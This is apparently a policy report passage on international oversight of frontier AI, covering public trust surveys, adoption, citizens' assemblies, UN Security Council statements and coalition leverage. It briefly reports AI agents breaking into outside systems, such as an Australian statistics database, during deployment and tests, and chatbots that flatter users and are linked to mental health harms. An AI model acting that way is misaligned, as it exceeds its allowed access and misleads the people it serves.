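The averages also hide large differences between countries. Stanford HAI, a research institute, reports that 81% of Singaporeans but only 31% of Americans trust their own government to regulate AI responsibly. In Singapore, 58% also say AI makes them anxious, so people can evidently worry about the technology and still trust the officials who regulate it.

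Governments can't assume that their approval will make AI more trusted, because an overseer may struggle to reassure people who trust it less than the product. In the Collective Intelligence Project's *A global snapshot of trust and AI*, respondents trusted only public research institutions and family doctors more than their chatbots. In the United States, Morning Consult's *AI Trust Report 2026* found that more people distrusted than trusted AI companies to use AI responsibly, and that the federal government did even worse.

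Rivalry between countries makes it harder for international bodies to earn public trust. Li (2026), in *Public Trust in Global AI Governance Across Geopolitical Rivals*, compared surveys in the United States and China and found that people in each country trusted their own government most on AI and the rival's least. An American test result may therefore do little to reassure the Chinese public, and vice versa. A finding signed by both governments might persuade more people, though Li did not test this.

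Americans' views of international oversight depend heavily on the question. Sargent, Scott and Caridi-Doyle (2026), in *Ensuring the Consent of the Governed*, surveyed 2,000 American adults in March and April 2025. On a ten-point scale, 78% rated the importance of monitoring the most capable AI at six or higher. When asked whom they would trust most to "manage and operate" such systems, respondents most often chose "none of the above". Among the actual options, they favoured multinational and public–private partnerships.

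This is encouraging for supporters of international cooperation, but running a system is different from inspecting someone else's. Support may also be shallow. Fathom's *AI Governance* reports that Americans' support for international coordination on artificial general intelligence falls sharply when the question makes clear that the United States would give up some control. Any serious agreement on limits would involve giving up some control.

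### Do safeguards change people's minds?

The largest experiments measure which rules people prefer. In December 2025, Lundgren and Tallberg ran a conjoint experiment with 14,239 adults in seven countries, reported in *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Participants chose between pairs of proposals whose features varied at random, which let the researchers estimate how much each feature mattered. Aiming a proposal at safety instead of innovation raised its chance of being chosen by 12 percentage points, while making the rules international instead of national raised it by only about three.

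That small preference for international rules varied by country. People in Brazil, Germany, India, South Africa and Britain preferred international rules, Chinese respondents preferred national ones, and Americans had no clear preference. *Mass Politics of Global AI Governance*, by Gallego, Kuo and Raviv, examined how 45,135 adults in six countries wanted an international agreement to be designed. In that study, conducted in mid-2024, people preferred agreements with many members, United Nations leadership and some means of enforcement.

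Lundgren and Tallberg expect that rules matching public preferences will earn more trust. This is plausible, but their experiment didn't test it. A person could prefer international rules in principle and still not trust AI more once those rules exist.

Some smaller studies do measure trust. *Certification Labels for Trustworthy AI* (Scharowski et al., 2023) surveyed 302 people about imagined uses of AI. A certification label increased both their trust and their stated willingness to use the system, especially when the stakes were high. But the questionnaire drew their attention to the label, and they might not act as they said they would.

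The evidence on government AI is less encouraging. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025), a review of attitude studies, includes a Portuguese survey that identified transparency and strong regulation as the most important elements in building trust. It also includes a 2023 experiment in Belgium, in which Bjorn Kleizen and colleagues told people about safeguards on government AI projects, such as legal compliance, human oversight and checks for discrimination. This information had little or no effect on trust or support, which depended much more on people's existing attitudes to government, privacy and AI. People may want safeguards and still not be reassured by an official description of them.

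Information can also reduce trust. In a survey experiment reported in *Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2025), some people read only about the benefits of using AI in public administration. Others also read that AI decisions might be hard to assess or contest, or that the government might become dependent on AI. Reading only about the benefits increased trust in government, but adding the risks reduced it sharply. If those risks are real, the lower level of trust is more justified. An overseer that publishes bad news should expect the same reaction.

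None of these experiments tested international oversight of frontier models. The closest test would be to show people the same safety result from a company, their own government and a joint team of foreign institutes, then record whether they used the product.

### Does trust lead to adoption?

International safety work can speed adoption in the way officials describe only if it makes AI more trustworthy or shows that AI already is. People then have to hear about the work, trust AI more because of it and use AI more as a result.

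Shared testing has improved evaluators' methods, so it could plausibly improve trustworthiness, but reaching the public is harder. In the survey by the University of Melbourne and KPMG, 48% of respondents reported limited knowledge of AI, and 36% didn't know that common technologies such as social media use it. Very few of these respondents are likely to have read a joint test report.

The best evidence that regulation increases trust comes from the OECD's *Trustworthy artificial intelligence in the public sector* (2026). Its 2025 survey listed six good outcomes of government AI, such as lower costs and fair treatment. People who expected their government to regulate new technologies appropriately were confident of 0.75 more of these outcomes, on average, than otherwise similar people. No other view of government that the survey measured was as strongly linked to this confidence. But a person's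 general faith in government could explain both opinions. Only 42% of people expected appropriate regulation.

People who trust AI more tend to use it more. The University of Melbourne and KPMG found a correlation of 0.48, so differences in trust account for about 23% (0.48²) of the variation in use. The correlation doesn't show that trust leads to use, since people may come to trust AI after using it and finding it helpful.

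Recent American trends suggest that people don't need to trust AI to use it. NORC's *AI Adoption Report* (2026) shows that the share of adults who never use AI in their personal lives fell from 51% in April 2025 to 38% that November. In March 2026, Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 76% of nearly 1,400 adults trusted AI rarely or only some of the time. Gallup (2026) reports that attitudes cooled in 2026 after improving for two years. Pew Research Center (2026) found that about one in four Americans used chatbots daily, but more adults expected AI to affect them badly than well. Low trust didn't stop use from growing, though use might have grown even faster if people had trusted AI more.

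Even if every step works, the effect shrinks because only some people go on to the next one. If 20% of 1,000 people who don't use AI hear about a new testing agreement, 25% of those trust AI more because of it, and 20% of that group start using AI, the agreement leads to 1,000 × 0.20 × 0.25 × 0.20 = 10 new users. These percentages are invented, but each would have to be much higher for oversight to have a large effect on consumers.

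The official claim is more plausible for organisations. A hospital or bank may have staff who read test reports, and may need evidence to satisfy a regulator or insurer before it buys an AI system. Even in these organisations, people may not want AI to work alone. In a Quinnipiac poll reported in The Decoder's *Americans are using AI more than ever while trusting it less*, 81% of respondents wanted both AI and a human doctor to read medical scans, even if AI had been proven more accurate.

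Safety work could also protect AI adoption by preventing a disaster. After the 2011 Fukushima accident in Japan, Germany shut eight of its seventeen reactors within months. A serious AI accident could likewise turn people in many countries against models that had nothing to do with it. Preventing such an accident seems a better argument for international oversight than the hope that test reports will reassure people, and it holds even if the public has never heard of NAAIMES.

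### Giving the public a part

Governments could also try to earn trust by letting people check or influence oversight. The main options are publication duties, citizens' assemblies and seats for civil society.

A duty to publish helps most if it lets people tell good products from bad ones. In 1998, Los Angeles County began making restaurants display hygiene grades. Ginger Jin and Phillip Leslie found in 2003 that customers paid attention to the grades and that fewer people went to hospital with food poisoning. But Daniel Ho and colleagues re-examined the data in 2019 and found no convincing evidence that the grades had reduced illness. So publication can change what people trust without making them safer. A useful notice about a frontier model would list the tests it failed and what the developer changed afterwards, rather than just reporting that it passed.

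In a citizens' assembly, people chosen by lottery hear evidence, discuss it and make recommendations. Belgium convened an assembly of 60 citizens in 2024 to discuss the future of AI in the EU, and the OECD describes its report. In an experiment with 3,102 Belgians, Lisa van Dijk and Jonas Lefevere (2023) found that an assembly increased political support, compared with an ordinary decision by politicians, if the government adopted its recommendations in full. If the government rejected them, support was lower than if it had never held an assembly.

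International bodies often can't promise to adopt a citizens' assembly's recommendations. In 2021 a Global Assembly of 100 people chosen by lottery sent a declaration to the Glasgow climate summit, where negotiators had no duty to respond. An assembly on frontier AI should have a narrower task, such as deciding which test results institutes must publish, and the institutes should agree beforehand to adopt its decision or explain publicly why not. The OECD found that only 32% of people expect their government to adopt views expressed in a public consultation, so a visible response might exceed many people's expectations.

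Civil society organisations attended NAAIMES's Seoul meeting, but attending gives them less influence than voting would. The International Labour Organization has let workers' and employers' delegates vote alongside governments since 1919. In survey experiments on climate negotiations, Thomas Bernauer and Robert Gampfer (2013) found that involving civil society made the process seem more legitimate to the public. Nobody knows whether the same would be true of AI oversight, and the groups with the money to attend may not represent the people most affected.

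The practical advantage of a seat over publication and assemblies is that its holder could read results too dangerous to publish. A consumer group's expert could confirm that a secret test took place and that the public summary was fair. The expert would need security clearance, enough technical help to understand the test, and the right to disagree publicly without revealing the details.

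## Who should coordinate: national control, coalitions or the United Nations

Governments have not agreed on which international body should oversee frontier AI, or on whether any should. The argument for coordinating across borders has four premises:

- Frontier AI can cause serious harm across borders.
- No state can contain that harm alone.
- Left to itself, each state has reason to take too few precautions or move too fast.
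- States have joint measures available that would work.

So far, AI has caused little harm across borders. OpenAI's agents entered an Australian statistics database, but nobody was hurt, and domestic courts and police can arguably handle most of what AI does to people today. However, an agent that can get into a statistics database may also be able to get into a hospital's, and other break-ins are known. *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk* (Stanciuc, 2026) mentions an earlier incident involving OpenAI's agents in May and four cases in which Anthropic's models reached outsiders' real systems during tests. The premise that AI can cause harm across borders is therefore fairly secure for cyberattacks. It is less certain for biological weapons, because although diseases spread between countries, AI might not help someone make such a weapon.

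Yoshua Bengio told the UN Security Council in September that it faced a threat that "none can contain alone", according to BNN Bloomberg's *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful* (2026). This is true of nearly every country, but the United States is a partial exception because its laws could cover most frontier developers. The lack of a treaty is therefore a poor excuse for American inaction. But those laws would not govern developers in China, so they would mostly delay the threat.

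Bengio also made a good objection to the premise about racing. He told the Council that the race "is not a law of nature" and that companies that say they would slow down if they could are able to do so. Anthropic has since unilaterally delayed a training run. If companies can choose to slow down, they may not need an international agreement to do it.

But a precaution can still cost a country more than it gains by acting alone. Suppose a precaution would cost a country $2 billion and reduce expected damage worldwide by $6 billion, with 25% of that damage otherwise falling on the United States and 20% on China. Taking the precaution would save the United States $1.5 billion in damage, or China $1.2 billion. Neither would act alone, although each country's precaution would leave the world $4 billion better off. If both act, worldwide damage falls by $12 billion, which saves the United States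 $3 billion and China $2.4 billion, and each pays $2 billion. A government that expected a large prize for winning the AI race would need a larger benefit to agree.

The premise that workable measures exist is the easiest to dispute. Test scores depend on who runs the test, no American law seems to have required OpenAI to report the July attack, and rival states have never inspected each other's AI. But the argument still holds if some measures fail. Contact lists, common incident forms and joint tests cost little, and they would be useful even if limits proved impossible to verify. The four premises therefore support modest coordination now. Anyone who wants an international body that can stop a training run also has to show that verification will be good enough when the body needs it.

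### What the permanent members told the Security Council

The Security Council's meeting of 23 September 2026 is a good record of where the main powers stand. The United States, China, France, the United Kingdom and Russia can each veto a Council resolution, so the Council can't impose rules that any of them rejects. France chaired the meeting and, according to the Center on International Cooperation, argued that the subject belonged there because AI makes it easier to get knowledge with both peaceful and harmful uses.

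**United States.** White House science adviser Michael Kratsios accepted dialogue but said it "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". He also said worries about control were not a reason to pause development, and offered allies and partners a share in the benefits, according to ABC News' *Tech leaders to UN* (2026). Jacob Helberg, an under secretary of state, had explained the reasoning in June, when he urged governments to treat AI mainly as an opportunity, according to Prokerala's *US rejects global AI governance* (2026). He argued that a country's sovereignty depends on its ability to contribute to future breakthroughs, which he called "innovation sovereignty".

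This position leaves room for considerable cooperation. The United States belongs to NAAIMES, and within days of the meeting it agreed on an incident channel with China. It objects to international bodies that could constrain American companies. Its best argument is probably that voters can remove a government that regulates badly, but nobody elects an international agency. However, American decisions on AI also affect people in other countries, who can't vote out the American government.

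Chinese Ambassador Fu Cong wanted the UN to be the main channel for governing AI, with a stronger voice for developing countries, Xinhua reported. He said AI should not become a game for rich countries and rich people, and called for better regulation, emergency response and cross-border cooperation on its risks. He wanted each country to be free to choose whose AI it uses, and warned that exclusive "small circles" would split technical standards and leave systems incompatible. Fu invited more countries to join the Shanghai-based World AI Cooperation Organization, which China proposed. Tanner and colleagues report that 29 countries signed its founding agreement in July.

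Setting up a separate organisation is slightly at odds with making the UN the main channel. Chinese officials describe the organisation as a way to deepen cooperation on innovation, so it is unclear whether it will work on testing frontier models. Fu's support for open-source AI also suits China's interests, because Chinese companies publish many of their best models. American talk of sharing benefits likewise suits the United States, because its companies sell access to their models.

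**France and other European states.** French Foreign Minister Jean-Noël Barrot said that AI's capabilities must not grow faster than people's ability to understand, assess and control them. He urged states to write common rules within the UN and set up a global mechanism for governing AI, according to Xinhua's summary of the meeting. Slovenia had issued a joint statement on AI and international security in December 2025, supported by France, Denmark and Greece. Stimson Center's *The UN Security Council in the AI Era* describes the statement as recognising both AI's potential and the risks of irresponsible use. At the UN's Geneva meeting in July, the EU asked for a credible, independent scientific baseline and warned against a race to the bottom. In November, however, France went ahead with its Paris declaration alongside a few willing governments and companies, without waiting for the UN.

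**United Kingdom.** Foreign Secretary Ed Miliband argued that company leaders were admitting they could not be left to prevent disaster, and that they were right. He wanted a single set of global standards and planned to pursue them through the G20, a group of large economies that Britain will chair in 2027. On 30 November, Prime Minister Andy Burnham proposed a "Manchester Compact" with four guardrails, set out in Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026):

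- People can tell when AI is going wrong and step in.
- Developers are open about risks and report incidents quickly.
- Independent experts can check how developers manage those risks.
- The public can be confident that AI is a force for good.

The guardrails on incident reports and independent checks could become standards fairly easily, but the last is more of a hope. The G20 includes both the United States and China, so it could reach more frontier developers than the Paris meeting did. But it works by consensus, so Washington could keep anything it disliked out of the compact. Britain also has reasons not to break with Washington. In the week of the Council meeting, it announced a military partnership on AI with the United States (Prime Minister's Office, *Prime Minister drives global work on artificial intelligence at UNGA*, 2026). Ministers promised to share their full G20 priorities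 only after the Miami summit (UK Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026).

In a statement reported by the legal news agency RAPSI, Russia's deputy ambassador, Alexander Repkin, doubted that the Council should lead. He said Western states were over-represented there and might use it to entrench their lead in AI, while Africa, Asia and Latin America would barely be heard. He wanted specialised forums to handle issues such as AI-assisted computer attacks. He also wanted dialogue to be between states and based on consensus, with each state deciding how to keep AI under human control. Like Kratsios, he objected to discussing AI only as a source of risk.

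Repkin has a point about representation. More than a quarter of UN members are African, but Africa has only three of the Security Council's fifteen seats, none of them permanent. His remedy would also protect Russia's freedom of action, because a consensus rule lets any one government block a common standard.

In late November, a General Assembly committee approved a Russian draft resolution on AI governance by 79 votes to 57. Belarus, Burkina Faso, Nicaragua and North Korea co-sponsored it. Kommersant, a Russian newspaper, reported 42 abstentions, while EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026) reported 47, citing the UN. The draft leaves out military AI, supports the UN's scientific panel and its dialogue on AI, and calls for the protection of human rights throughout an AI system's life. Its sponsors stress that no select group of states or companies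 should have a monopoly on AI, according to the Russian news outlet Vesti.

The United States and the EU objected, though the EU probably did not oppose the panel itself, since it had asked for independent science in July. A less divisive sponsor might have faced less opposition. The full Assembly is due to consider the draft in December, but approval would not bind any state or company.

### What the invited speakers asked for

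Bengio and the heads of three companies also addressed the Council. The table takes their proposals mainly from Xinhua's report, and Bengio's call for licensing from Stanciuc.

| Speaker | Main concern | Requests |
|---|---|---|
| Yoshua Bengio, UN scientific panel | Catastrophic misuse, concentration of power and loss of control | A common definition of AI incidents, shared reporting, licences for frontier AI, and agreements to promote AI that is safe by design |
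| Sam Altman, OpenAI | Loss of human control | Common standards for measuring capabilities and risks, rapid incident reporting, and secure channels for sharing vulnerabilities |
| Dario Amodei, Anthropic | Misuse, including biological weapons, and loss of control | Narrow agreements that every state can support, ways to verify them, common tests, and notification of globally significant incidents |
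| Clément Delangue, Hugging Face | Powerful AI in the hands of a few companies and countries | Stronger standards for disclosing incidents, mandatory sharing of full agent traces, and more open-source AI |

All four wanted better incident reporting, which makes it a promising subject for an early agreement. It would also cost developers much less than getting a licence. Delangue's version goes furthest because it includes an agent's trace, the complete record of what the agent did. His company had to reconstruct the July attack from its own side, so he has good reason to want such records. But publishing a full trace could reveal working attack methods or personal data. Developers could first give it to the victim and a trusted institute, then publish an edited version later.

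Altman told the Council that companies should not build systems without strong evidence that they can align them, monitor them and keep them safe. OpenAI could adopt that rule without waiting for the UN. An international standard would mainly help by applying the same rule to OpenAI's competitors and letting someone other than OpenAI judge the evidence.

### The UN's Scientific Panel and Global Dialogue

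The UN has two new bodies for AI. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI assesses the evidence, and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance gives governments and others a place to discuss how to govern AI. Both came from the Global Digital Compact, which UN members adopted in 2024.

Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa co-chair the Panel, which has 40 members from all five UN regions. Tanner and colleagues describe its first report, which was presented in July and covered seven areas, from the science of AI to human rights and child safety. The Panel documented links between severe mental health harms and chatbots that flatter or agree with their users too readily. It also found that reliable ways to control agents were not keeping up with what agents can do. The co-chairs chose not to make policy recommendations because they thought recommendations would politicise the evidence.

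That restraint makes the Panel's findings easier for rival governments to accept, but someone else must decide how to act on them. The Panel publishes its main report only once a year, although it can issue shorter briefs, as it did on agents in September. Participants at a July meeting held by Tanner and colleagues noticed that the Panel and the International AI Safety Report raised many of the same concerns. Bengio chairs one and co-chairs the other, so this overlap is weaker confirmation than agreement between two unconnected groups would be.

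The ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia led the Dialogue's first meeting, in Geneva on 6–7 July. Companies, researchers and civil society joined all 193 member states. They discussed AI's opportunities, unequal access, safety, and human rights and oversight. Some participants considered the meeting the first real chance for governments of poorer countries to shape global AI governance, while others found the discussion too abstract.

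The Panel has a three-year mandate, but the Dialogue's mandate covers only one more session, in New York in May 2027. In November, Secretary-General António Guterres called for common baselines for frontier systems, shared methods of evaluating and verifying risks, and a multilateral framework with independent oversight, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026). The two-day session in May is unlikely to deliver all of this, but it could give the Dialogue a mandate to continue. Guterres is also stepping down after ten years, and Hickok, Rotenberg and colleagues (2026), in *A Defining Moment for the United Nations and the Future of AI*, consider the choice of his successor critical.

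### Coalitions, the two leading powers or everyone

The Center on International Cooperation sees AI governance advancing through coalitions of like-minded states, a narrow deal between the United States and China, and UN processes open to all states. These three routes have different strengths.

| | Coalitions of willing states | The United States and China | Universal UN processes |
|---|---|---|---|
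| Membership | Whoever agrees; the G7 includes Washington but not Beijing, and the Paris signatories include neither | Two governments | 193 states |
| Speed | Weeks or months for a declaration | Potentially very fast, but talks can stop in a political crisis | Slow; the Dialogue meets once a year |
| Expertise | Several experienced testing institutes | Most of the leading developers' staff, plus government specialists | A strong scientific panel, but no testing institute of its own |
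| Legitimacy | Good among members, weaker outside | Weak, since nobody else has a say | The widest, though members include governments their own people can't remove |
| Hold over leading developers | Depends on whether Washington takes part and on the size of the members' markets | The strongest, through each country's own laws | None, unless states turn decisions into law |

The G7 summit in Évian, France, in June showed that a coalition can bring together many governments and companies but may do little with them. Leaders had lunch with executives from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Mistral and Salesforce. India, Kenya, South Korea, Brazil and Egypt also took part in discussions. Apart from child safety, the talks on AI centred on supply chains, incident sharing and infrastructure. The leaders adopted nine declarations, including one on a safer digital space for children, but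 none mentioned the G7's own Hiroshima process, even though its reporting framework had been updated a month earlier. That omission could make companies that answered the framework's questionnaire doubt that anyone will read their answers.

An agreement between Washington and Beijing could change developers' behaviour fastest, but the two governments would choose measures that benefited themselves. Suppose the precaution in the earlier example cost each of them $3 billion instead of $2 billion. If both took it, the world would gain $12 billion for a total cost of $6 billion. But the United States would only break even and China would lose $0.6 billion, so they would probably leave it out of the agreement. Other countries, which would have gained $6.6 billion, therefore need a way to ask for the precaution, and perhaps to offer something in return.

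A universal process includes every country, but it is poorly suited to handling emergencies or settling the details of a test. It makes more sense for the United States and China to exchange urgent warnings, for coalitions of institutes to develop testing methods, and for the UN to give every country the evidence and a chance to object. Countries outside a coalition would then need to be able to adopt its standards without joining its political camp. China is unlikely to accept a test it had no part in writing, so there is good reason to take the methods to an international standards committee where Chinese experts already sit.

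### Pax Silica and coordination against a rival

Some coalitions have a different purpose. The US State Department launched Pax Silica in December 2025 to secure supply chains for chips, AI and rare earths, a group of metals used in electronics. China processes most of the world's rare earths, and Pax Silica's members want to depend less on China. Ten more partners, including the EU, Germany and the Netherlands, joined at a summit in June 2026, bringing the total to 24. At that summit, the United States and 34 other countries also signed a statement promoting AI for economic growth.

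Pax Silica helps its members manage without China, but a joint safety test is more useful if China takes part. Pax Silica could still help safety indirectly. American officials plan a pilot with Panama's ports to record the origin of chip and mineral shipments and speed them through customs. Similar records could help inspectors count AI chips, but China would have little reason to trust a register built by a group that excludes it. The group may also make Chinese officials more suspicious of Western safety proposals.

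Countries don't divide neatly into camps, though. Germany and the Netherlands also joined September's call for control of frontier models, and El Salvador joined Pax Silica while its ambassador was co-chairing the UN Dialogue.

### Countries that want access as well as safety

Many governments have a more immediate worry about being left out of AI than about losing control of it, which helps explain why they ranked capacity above safety in the consultations before the Geneva meeting. The UN Panel found that to influence how AI develops, countries need infrastructure, trained people and capable public services as well as access to AI products. The 191 UN members other than the United States and China share only about a tenth of the computing power in the largest AI supercomputers.

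A country without frontier developers can do little to make frontier models safer, so it is reasonable for its government to concentrate on what it can gain. But poorer countries are not indifferent to the danger. During the week of the Council meeting, Liberia's ambassador, Lewis G. Brown II, warned against letting today's hesitation become "tomorrow's catastrophe".

Several offers of help are available. In July, China's government released a plan for cooperation in eight areas, including computing, open ecosystems and security. Britain has offered other countries the expertise of its AI Security Institute. A new UN-backed commission of about 44 members, including heads of state and technology executives, is prioritizing the 2.2 billion people who are still offline. Guterres has called for guaranteed access for developing countries.

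A supplier can withdraw a country's access to a model unless that access is guaranteed. Cameron Kerry, one of the researchers who studied the summer's summits, argued in July that the Trump administration's embargo on Anthropic's latest models had badly damaged the administration's hopes of exporting American AI. Access to an open-weight model can't be withdrawn once it has been downloaded, which protects countries that rely on it but also lets criminals keep using it.

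Access and safety can support each other. With computing power and trained evaluators, Kenya could run its own tests on open-weight models in Swahili instead of mostly helping to judge answers. The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which limits chemicals that damage the ozone layer, is a possible model. China and India joined only after richer members agreed in 1990 to create a fund to help developing countries comply. A similar fund for AI could pay for computing time and training, and in return recipients would report incidents and take part in joint tests. The fund should not pay for every use of AI, because spreading the most dangerous capabilities would undermine safety.

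### Can a coalition work without Washington and Beijing?

Most of the governments behind September's call and the Paris declaration have no frontier developer of their own. They can still set conditions for selling AI in their markets, and their leverage depends largely on how many of them act together.

Suppose a developer earns $50 billion a year, and a coalition demands an outside review that would delay its models and cost it $8 billion. The developer would leave the coalition's markets if they accounted for 10% of its sales, since leaving would cost only $5 billion, but at 25% leaving would cost $12.5 billion and it would do better to accept the review. A cheaper demand, such as prompt incident reports, would work with a much smaller coalition. OpenAI's early notice to the European Commission about the July attack suggests that the EU already has some influence of this kind.

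The threat is weaker than these figures suggest, because a coalition that shut out a leading model would also hurt its own businesses and might leave its cyber defenders with worse tools. The United States could also retaliate. In August 2025, Trump threatened tariffs on countries whose digital rules he thought discriminated against American technology companies. Market rules are also hard to apply to models that a developer uses only internally, unless governments make reviews of internal use a condition of selling the developer's other products.

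The 1997 treaty banning anti-personnel landmines went ahead without the United States, China or Russia. More than 160 countries joined, and members destroyed tens of millions of mines. But in 2025 Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states decided to leave, citing the threat from Russia. Landmines are also an easier case than frontier AI, because each member could destroy its own mines. A coalition without frontier developers has few dangerous models to give up, so it has to change what companies do in other countries.

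Its members have some influence over chips, because the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines needed to print the most advanced ones. In principle, the Netherlands could allow exports only to chipmakers whose customers accept safety reviews. But the machines contain American parts, which gives the United States a say over their export, and the restriction would not affect chips already in data centres. It would also put a large Dutch industry at risk for a rule that the country's most powerful ally opposes. Reporting and testing conditions, backed by a large shared market, seem a more realistic place to start.
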